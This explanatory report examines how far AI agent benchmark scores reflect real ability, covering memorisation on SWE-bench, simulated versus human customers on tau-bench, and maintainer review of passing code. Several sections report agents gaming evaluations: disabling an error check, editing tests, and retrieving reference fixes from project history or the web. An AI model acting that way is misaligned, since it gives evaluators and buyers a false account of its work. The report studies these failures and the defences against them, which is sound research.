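Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to separate the two by disguising both new and old tasks. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behaviour. A program translated between the invented names and the real ones so that the original tests could still grade the result.

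| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its drop probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark. For the other three models, the invented names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by two points at most. The agents also took much longer to navigate the code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the real names and 217 with the invented ones, and submitted the same fix both times.

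The new tasks were 110 issues posted after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The model passed 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise does not in itself make a task harder, but the evidence is weak. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 mini passed about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would be fewer than five tasks, and chance could easily hide a drop that small.

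Chen and colleagues also measured recall by having experts reveal each issue piece by piece and check what the model added. Every model recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, and part of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The disguise lowered no model's score by more than 11.2 points on the full benchmark, so models seem to have been exposed to many more tasks than they solved because of that exposure. The true effect could still be larger than the drop, because an agent that remembers the logic of a fix can apply it even when the names have changed.

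Some of this familiarity is useful outside the test, for example to a company whose software is built on Django, but it does not help a company with private code.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only an issue and the project's name and asked which file needed to change. They compared the results on old and new issues. The results below are for OpenAI's o3 on issues that did not mention a file path.

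| Source of the issues | Correct file named |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Other tasks in the original SWE-bench | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50% |
| Issues from other popular Python projects | 47% |

Verified contains clearer issues, which may explain its lead over the rest of SWE-bench. Clarity can't explain the 13-point gap between the other old tasks and the newer ones, because nobody filtered either group for it. Exposure to the old issues is a likely cause, although projects also grow and move their files over time. The gap does not translate directly into a difference in pass rates, because an agent working on a task can search the code for the right file.

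Liang and colleagues also showed models the code just before a change and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of the Verified tasks. But many of these fixes are only a line or two long, so a good programmer would sometimes write the same code without having seen it. The researchers ran this experiment only on Verified, so there is no baseline for how often such matches happen by coincidence.

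Two papers from May 2025 compared pass rates on complete tasks and found larger gaps. *SWE-rebench* (2025) ran the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 in the same scaffold on old and new tasks. The model passed 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% of tasks based on issues from March and April 2025. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold passed 43.2% of Verified and 19.3% of SWE-bench Live.

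These gaps are probably due in large part to harder or lower-quality tasks. The SWE-rebench paper says that some of its automatically built tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone. On SWE-bench Live, the average reference fix changes 103 lines, several times more than on Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines.

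Comparisons within SWE-bench Live avoid some of these differences, and they show a much smaller effect. The agent passed 23.0% of the 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.9% of the 1,103 tasks from other projects. The difference of 4.1 points has a standard error of about 3.1, so it could be chance. However, the other projects were smaller, which should have made their tasks easier. The pass rate also showed no clear trend between issues from early 2024 and early 2025, although it should have fallen if the model had memorised many of the older fixes.

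The better-controlled comparisons are therefore consistent with an effect of roughly 5 to 10 points, while the gaps of about 20 points combine the effects of exposure and difficulty. None of these studies tested the models that score above 95% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Fixes found during the test

In 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its own logs for agents that had cheated, then had people check the successful cases. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the code twice. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. In one of them, it disabled the check reporting an error. These cases added a percentage point or less to each model's score, although CAISI's search may have missed some.

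Lookups were far more common in a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. The score fell by 14 points when Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, according to Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026).

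The 63% figure overstates how much the agent depended on lookups. Opus 4.8's published score on SWE-bench Pro was 69.2%. If Cursor's starting score was similar, tasks with retrieved fixes made up about 44 points of it, but the score fell by only 14 points without lookups. The agent could apparently solve about two-thirds of those tasks unaided. Still, a 14-point gain from lookups is larger than most differences between leading models.

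The audits differ in benchmark, model and settings, so they don't show whether cheating is becoming more common. But newer agents are better at finding information, and CAISI warns that cheating may become a bigger problem as models improve.

### GAIA and live search

Copied answers are harder to detect on GAIA because its tasks involve finding information online. An agent that reads a web page containing the answer may have done what the question asked, so a reviewer has to check whether the page is a legitimate source or a copy of GAIA's questions and answers.

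For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues searched logs from four benchmarks, but GAIA was not one of them, so their findings are only indirect evidence about GAIA. On AssistantBench, which also asks questions that require web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. They also found that an example agent distributed with tau-bench had real test tasks in its instructions, and they discarded its results.

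Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how finding answers online affected agents' scores on medical and exam questions. On MedMCQA, Alibaba's Tongyi research agent found pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered about 97% of those correctly, compared with 84% when it found pages related to the benchmark but not the answers. If the two groups of questions were equally difficult, a 13-point advantage on a quarter of the questions would add about 3 points to the agent's overall score. The largest effect on any of the six benchmarks was about 4 points.

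The same thing could happen on GAIA's public questions, whose answers are online. High scores on the hidden questions are therefore better evidence of research skill.

### Possible cheating and actual cheating

Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got high scores on eight benchmarks, including GAIA, without solving any tasks. Their result shows that the scoring can be exploited, but it is not evidence that any developer got a published score this way.

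There is direct evidence of cheating for some other scores. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench found multiple cases of cheating and of agents exploiting loopholes, such as reading solutions online. They now require logs for every passing trial on their leaderboard, give a trial zero if the agent exploited a loophole, and remove the whole submission if there was cheating.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Poolside, which develops coding models, describes becoming suspicious when its model's score on SWE-bench Pro suddenly jumped above those of much larger models but its scores on other benchmarks did not. The agent had been finding the reference fixes in the projects' stored history.

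Jain's results show that an agent with open access to repository history and the web can gain many points, but they come from Cursor's own runs. Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8 may be inflated in the same way if its agent had similar access.

### Remedies and their costs

A model is least likely to have seen the answers to private tasks. OpenAI favours tests like GDPval, where professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the work, but it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders also can't check private tasks, so buyers have to trust the test's owner to find faults like those in SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, about 30% of which OpenAI later judged broken.

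Fresh tasks take less work to produce because software can collect them automatically. *SWE-rebench* describes a collection of more than 21,000 tasks and a leaderboard that flags any result in which the issues are older than the model. But automatic collection lowers the quality of the tasks. The model used to check whether each task's tests are fair agreed with human reviewers only 67% of the time. Tasks also stop being fresh when the next model comes out, and replacing them makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

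Cutting off agents' internet access, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified, stops them from looking up many answers, but testers must first install all the software the agents might need. CAISI left the internet on for that reason. Without internet access, GAIA would need a stored copy of the web, which would make it a less realistic test of research.

Testers should isolate the grader too. In CAISI's logs, o4-mini edited the tests on eight tasks, but the edits didn't affect its score because SWE-bench restores the original tests before grading. This protection takes almost no effort, but it can't detect a bad fix that passes the original tests. Poolside found more shortcuts after it removed the project history, including some that no repair to the benchmark could prevent.

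Log review can catch such shortcuts, but it takes expert time. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested whether language models could do a first review of the logs. Their scanners found agents copying human fixes from the project history on SWE-bench Verified. Across several benchmarks, a scanner using GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases in which an agent had access to the answer, and one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%. The published accuracy figures imply that only about four in ten of GPT-5.4's warnings were correct.

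Mohl and colleagues calculate that reviewers must read about 75 logs without finding a violation to rule out a violation rate above 5%, or about 120 if they use a scanner that misses half the cases. Reading logs is much less useful for detecting memorisation, because a log shows what the agent did during the test, not what the model saw in training. OpenAI could trace edit_only to memory only because GPT-5.2 mentioned the Django version in its reasoning.

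## Experiments with human customers in place of simulated ones

Even when the grader is sound and the agent hasn't memorised the answer, an agent can pass a tau-bench task because the customer was easy to deal with. A language model normally plays the customer, so researchers have measured its effect by giving the role to people while keeping the tasks, agent and grader the same. Each participant reads an instruction like the one the simulated customer gets, chats with the agent in that role, and ends the conversation when the request seems settled. Apart from chance, any change in the pass rate comes from the customer's side of the conversation.

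### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Three people played the customer in each of tau-bench's 165 original tasks, for a total of 495 conversations with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

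The agent passed 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its pass rate was higher when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Each of these figures has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain the 14-point gap. Luck probably raised the 77.8% slightly, since it is the highest of many results.

Four of the 31 simulators were models that developers had trained specially to imitate people. The agent passed less often with these four than with people. Zhou and colleagues doubt that they are more realistic than the others, and think they are too weak to follow a complicated role. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

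The people in the experiment were also more careful than a random group of customers. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which a participant had played the role badly, for example by inventing a customer number. In a trial on 51 conversations, this filter rejected 15, including six that a researcher considered acceptable. Without the filter, the experiment would have included more confused customers, and the agent might well have passed less often.

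### How people write to an agent

The simulated customers wrote longer and more polite messages than people did. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a word such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express doubt, as in "maybe" or "not sure" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
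| Propose another approach, as in "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, the customer Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, and the agent had to ask again. Later it asked which order the purifier was in, and the participant answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and zip code in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three messages, while the participant needed eight.

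People also objected more bluntly when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised. When the agent pointed out that another booking didn't match the trip the customer had described, GPT-4o told it to add three bags to that booking anyway.

Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. The agent doesn't have to ask for details if the customer volunteers them all, and its ability to recover from mistakes isn't tested if the customer politely accepts them. The counts are approximate because they rely on lists of words and patterns. They also don't show which difference in behaviour lowered the pass rate.

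To compare the simulators, the researchers combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour, one compares the agent's success with simulators and with people, and one compares the simulators' opinions of the agent with people's. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Stronger models were not reliably better at the role. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the small model GPT-4o mini scored 72.1.

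A simulator can behave quite unlike people and still give roughly the right pass rates. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap between the agent's success rate with a simulator and with people at each level, and averaged the gaps. The average was 34 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Gemini's overall index was only 61.9. Two groups of people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure. Much of that difference is probably chance, because each group had only one conversation per task, but the result still suggests that some simulators gave pass rates close to those with people.

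Asking a simulator to act more naturally did not fix the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people, showed no more emotion than before, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

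### When the customer and the grader disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the grader to be successful, compared with 67% of those that passed. They considered the other 33% of the passed conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. The grader's verdict was therefore almost no help in predicting whether a customer would be satisfied. Participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were also nearly the same for both groups.

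Many of the customers who were unhappy with a conversation that the grader passed had probably been correctly refused something that policy forbade. One survey option was that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. The grader passed 81% of the conversations for which customers chose this option.

The customers who were happy with a failed conversation are harder to interpret. Some were probably right, since about half of the original airline tasks have known faults. Others may have believed an agent that said it had done something it hadn't, or that had got the details wrong. A customer who noticed a wrong refund a week later would change their answer, but a one-off study ends before participants could notice. Their verdicts are good evidence of how the service felt, but much weaker evidence of whether the agent did the job.

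Simulated customers can't replace people in the survey either. When GPT-5.1 filled it in, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 2. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the pass rate over three runs averaged 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by almost nine points by switching the customer model.

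The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the groups they compared had about 40 people. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks, one of which was a version of Yusuf Rossi's exchange of a keyboard and a thermostat. The instructions no longer included the customers' names or personalities, so participants could write as they normally would.

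To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times on every retail task. They picked three tasks that the agent never passed, three that it passed once, and so on up to three that it always passed. By design, the average pass rate with simulated customers was 50%. With the American participants it was 45.2%, but the gap varied with the difficulty of the task. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on the tasks it had never passed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on those it had passed three times out of five.

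The results on the hardest tasks are surprising partly because of how the researchers chose those tasks. An agent can fail a task five times in a row through bad luck. If every success rate from 0 to 100% were equally common, tasks that failed all five runs would succeed about 14% of the time on average in further runs, not 0%. Likewise, tasks that passed three of five runs would succeed about 57% of the time. With these estimates, the gaps shrink to 17 and 18 points, which are still large, but each level had only three tasks. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 also moved to a different level.

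The agent's success also depended on who the customer was. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Participants | Tasks passed | Average gap from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
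| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries could be chance, but the difference between the two American groups is too large to be. After allowing for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for the other group. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent passed 52.1% of the tasks for one group and 33.4% for the other, which had only 22 people.

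The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, on 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. The study doesn't show that features of the dialect caused these errors, because participants reported how they usually speak and the researchers did not test different wordings of the same message. Whatever the cause, the difference would not show up in a pass rate from simulated customers.

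### Why the error can go either way

Both studies found that simulated customers gave too high a pass rate on average, but their results differ for particular tasks and simulators. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, pass rates with GPT-4o simulating the customer were too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderate ones, and these errors could cancel out. With human customers who spoke Standard American English, the overall pass rate was 50.6%, close to the simulated 50%, even though the gap within each difficulty level averaged 11.7 points.

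A cooperative customer raises the score, but one that makes mistakes lowers it, for example by forgetting a request or agreeing to the wrong exchange. Which effect is larger depends on the task and on the model playing the customer. On tau2-bench, Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made at least one mistake in 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telecom ones, though most of these mistakes were not serious enough to prevent success.

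The serious mistakes occurred in 12% of the retail conversations. If the agent failed in about 26% of the retail conversations, as it did overall, those mistakes could account for nearly half of the failures. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar share when they read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, blaming the customer for 40% of the failures. In 45 failed conversations with people, they blamed the customer for 62%.

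Two projects that used simulated phone calls made similar counts. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), reviewers looked at failed calls on tasks that text agents could do. In *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), native speakers reviewed calls in six languages.

| Source | Customer | Failed conversations reviewed | Customer at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | People | 45 | 62% |
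| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | 45 | 40% |
| *τ-Voice*, tasks that fail even with clear audio | GPT-4.1 | 43 | 21% |
| *τ-Voice*, tasks that fail only with realistic audio | GPT-4.1 | 48 | 10% |
| *τ-Multilingual* | GPT-5.5 | 104 | 5% |

Newer simulators probably make fewer mistakes, but the table exaggerates the improvement. Voice agents make more errors themselves, such as mishearing a name, so the simulated customer causes a smaller share of the failures. Making fewer mistakes also doesn't make a simulator more like a person. As the remaining mistakes disappear, the simulator's cooperation may be the only thing still distorting scores, which would then be too high more consistently.

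### What real customers add

Experiments with people show how large the gap is but not which customer habits cause it. To find the causes, other researchers have given simulated customers one difficult habit at a time.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, simulated customers who send fragments such as "Book train, 2" or press send halfway through a sentence. A program tracked what the customer had said and made sure that every necessary detail eventually reached the agent. Agents still passed fewer tasks, so incomplete messages can cause failures even when the agent gets all the facts.

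*ECom-Bench* (2025) tests online shopping support, with instructions that set the customer's mood, patience and clarity. The paper reports GPT-4o's results as the agent on 20 tasks that were especially sensitive to these traits.

| Simulated customer | pass^1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, patient and clear | 58.3% | 30% |
| Angry, but patient and clear | 55.0% | 30% |
| Impatient, but calm and clear | 48.1% | 20% |
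| Vague, but calm and patient | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry, impatient and vague | 40.0% | 10% |

Vague customers appear to lower the pass rate the most and angry customers the least, but with only 20 tasks, differences of a few points mean little. The agent passed two of the 20 tasks on all three attempts with the most difficult customer, compared with six with the easiest. The tasks were chosen for their sensitivity, so the effect on an ordinary mix of requests would be smaller.

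In Shim and colleagues' study, impatient customers became angry when the agent reported a failure or took too long, and they stayed unpleasant for the rest of the conversation. Other customers wanted to chat about a holiday and complained if the agent ignored the topic. Both kinds made agents worse at managing the conversation. With difficult customers, agents also handed cases to a human colleague too readily. The researchers removed eight tasks in which handing over was the correct outcome, because an agent that gave up would have passed them.

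**Changed or impossible requests.** Some tau-bench customers change their minds, and GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, proposed another approach more than twice as often as people did, so a lack of changes doesn't explain why it was easier to serve. Simulated customers are less likely to ask for something the company doesn't offer, because their instructions come from tasks that the agent's tools can handle. Shim and colleagues added such requests, such as asking for a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option, and every agent they tested did worse.

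In March 2026, *τ-Voice* reported how many percentage points the retail pass rate changed when noise, other accents and interruptions were added one at a time to clear calls in American English.

| Added to the call | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and a poor connection | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Other accents | −1 | −11 | −18 |
| Interruptions, coughs and asides | −11 | −14 | +4 |
| All of these | −15 | −26 | −10 |

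Each pass rate has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the small changes may be due to chance. The 18-point drop for xAI's agent is less likely to be chance, and it would affect only callers with other accents. But a speech generator produced the accents, so recordings of real callers could give different results.

Voice agents had improved by September, when xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 passed an average of 75.1% of tasks across six languages in *τ-Multilingual*. The best agent in March had passed 38% of realistic calls in English. Averaged over the five voice set-ups tested, pass rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within about 3 points of the English rate, but the rate was 14.7 points lower than English in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin.

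Many of the Korean and Mandarin calls went wrong at the start, when the agent tried to confirm the caller's identity. Korean and Chinese names put the family name first, and agents often entered the two parts in the wrong order. Agents successfully looked up the customer in 81% to 85% of English calls but only 26% to 56% of Korean ones.

Grok's calls lasted 24.7 minutes on average, about twice as long as its competitors' calls. The March test cut calls off after 20 minutes, so part of the improvement may come from giving agents more time. *τ-Voice* acknowledges that its simulated caller is more patient than real ones and has a perfect memory. Real callers might hang up much sooner, which the pass rate doesn't take into account.

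### Role-play, single agents and the case for simulators

The human participants were playing a part, which may have made the agent look worse than it would in a real shop. A real customer knows which water bottle they want to return, but a participant has to remember a stranger's order and several conditions from a written instruction. This probably explains some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on the participants. Yao and colleagues had also refined the instructions by watching how a simulated customer interpreted them, so the wording may suit language models better than people.

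Paid role-play could make the agent look better in other ways. Participants had no money at stake and little reason to get angry, and they may have kept their messages short to finish sooner. Zhou and colleagues also note that their participants mostly spoke English as their main language and represent only one population. The 63.6% is therefore an estimate of how the agent does with paid participants, and its pass rate with a real company's customers could be higher or lower.

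Each study also tested only one agent with people, GPT-5.2 in one and GPT-4o in the other. Newer models have replaced both and may handle short or vague messages better. More importantly, a study with one agent can't show whether tests with simulated customers rank agents in the wrong order. A company could still use these tests to choose the best agent if they raised every agent's score by ten points, but not if some agents depend more than others on a cooperative customer.

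The main argument for keeping simulators is that human customers are hard to recruit in large numbers. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people for 495 conversations, but they could run about 15,000 with language models. A developer who changes an agent every day can't recruit hundreds of people each time. A simulator also gives each version of the agent a similar customer, though the comparison is fair only if the simulator and its settings stay the same.

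Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people play the customer in a smaller set of the same tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. The developer would report whether the agents ranked in the same order with human customers as with simulated ones. With 165 human conversations per agent, the difference between two agents' pass rates would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the check could confirm a lead of 15 points but not one of 5. Many of the leads on tau-bench's leaderboards are smaller than 5 points.

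## Expert review of work that passed the tests

SWE-bench checks code with software tests, but a project's maintainer might reject code that works. Several groups have therefore had experts either review agents' work as they would a colleague's or write down in advance what they would accept.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released between June 2024 and September 2025. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the other 31 only to look for work that the tests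 had wrongly rejected, and found little.

METR put each change into a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the change on GitHub, where they normally work, and either accepted it or asked for revisions. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it, and mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The review was more lenient than a real one because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which the agents had not been told to write.

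### Correcting for the reviewers

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, even though their projects had already merged all of them. On average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree about.

To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept an agent's change on 34% of tasks, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. A change that failed the tests counts as rejected.

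After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 makes it about 47% larger. Since this added 10.7 points, the unadjusted acceptance rate must have been about 23%.

| Average of the five models | Share of all tasks | Share of passing changes |
|---|---|---|
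| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 40% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 34% | 58% |

In its summary, METR says roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged. This figure is between the 60% that maintainers rejected and the 42% that remains after the adjustment.

The adjustment is less certain than METR's margins of error suggest, because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. That figure comes from only 47 human changes, so its standard error is about 7 points. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true figure were 54% and grow to about 30 if it were 82%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes from their own projects and judged them more leniently, which would make the agents look worse by comparison.

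METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The agents' scores still fell by roughly half, so objections to final details can't explain most of the gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the change broke other parts of the project. The most serious was that the change did not properly resolve the issue, which makes it a false pass even by SWE-bench's own standard.

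METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to these failures, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This is consistent with stricter tests by Wang and colleagues, who estimated that at least 11% of other agents' passing changes were wrong.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes that passed the tests differed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more of its changes accepted than 3.7, though on many tasks where 3.7 had failed outright, it wrote code that worked but was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, practically a tie, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse. A team choosing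 between them by pass rate would not have known that GPT-5's code meant more work for its reviewers.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when its work was graded by the tests and 8 minutes when it was graded by the maintainers. Most SWE-bench tasks are short, so METR had to extrapolate, and it trusts only the finding that the tests give a much longer horizon than the maintainers' grading does.

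### Whether the gap is growing

The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so this difference could be chance. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. Across the three projects, the gap widened on Sphinx and pytest but seemed to narrow on scikit-learn. METR calls the results weak evidence that real progress is slower than the scores suggest.

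The gap could widen in this way without passing changes getting worse. If maintainers always accepted 58% of passing changes, after adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate would fall 13 points from about 32%, and Sonnet 4.5's would fall 28 points from about 66%. The two models came out 15 months apart, so the gap would widen by about 11 points a year, close to what METR measured.

### What METR does not claim

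Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, so METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write mergeable code. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems with style and conventions. An agent that needs one round of comments may still save a maintainer time, but the study did not measure that.

The review also differed from ordinary code review. Projects normally run automatic checks on every proposed change, but these no longer worked on the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. Maintainers also saw the same issue several times with different solutions, which could have made them harsher or more lenient, but METR looked for such an effect and found none. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold.

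The bigger limitation now is the age of the models in METR's review. The Decoder noted that it did not include even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were both already in use in March. It also reports METR researcher Joel Becker's comment that when capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes fast. Even if Becker is right about how soon agents will write mergeable code, a test score can still overstate their usefulness at that point, because agents also get better at passing the tests. Claude Opus 5's 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified could correspond to a much higher share of mergeable changes than METR found, but estimating that share would take a new review.

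### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to make the maintainer's decision repeatable. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who built 150 tasks from their own code and spent more than 40 hours on each. The agent gets the project's guidelines for tests and style and a short description of the task, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro.

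Maintainers write the review criteria in advance and do not read the agent's code during the test. Some criteria are blockers, and missing one would stop a merge. The others measure quality, and missing one would not. A change that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. A change that clears every blocker can therefore still lose points for quality, so an overall score of 45% means that at least 45% of the changes cleared every blocker, not that maintainers would merge exactly 45%.

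The grader combines several methods:

- Hidden tests check behaviour. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names the agent chose, to avoid failing good work as SWE-bench did in the pylint task.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there has not detected the problem.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may touch and how much it may change.
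- A language model reads the change and judges matters such as readability.

One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, is to write a single function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function, but for warnings several lines long it used the function only for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. Under the criteria this is a blocker, so the change scored zero. The objection is sensible, though another maintainer might have merged the change and tidied it up afterwards.

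Each task's author checks the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid solution unlike the expected one to see if it fails. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors, but the figure is hard to interpret because they describe it in one place as fewer false passes than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer false passes and false failures than other leading benchmarks.

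### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, draws on 55% more projects and adds tasks such as closing security holes and speeding up slow code. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and it has 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug that also exists in a similar part of the code, the agent should find and fix it there too.

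| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

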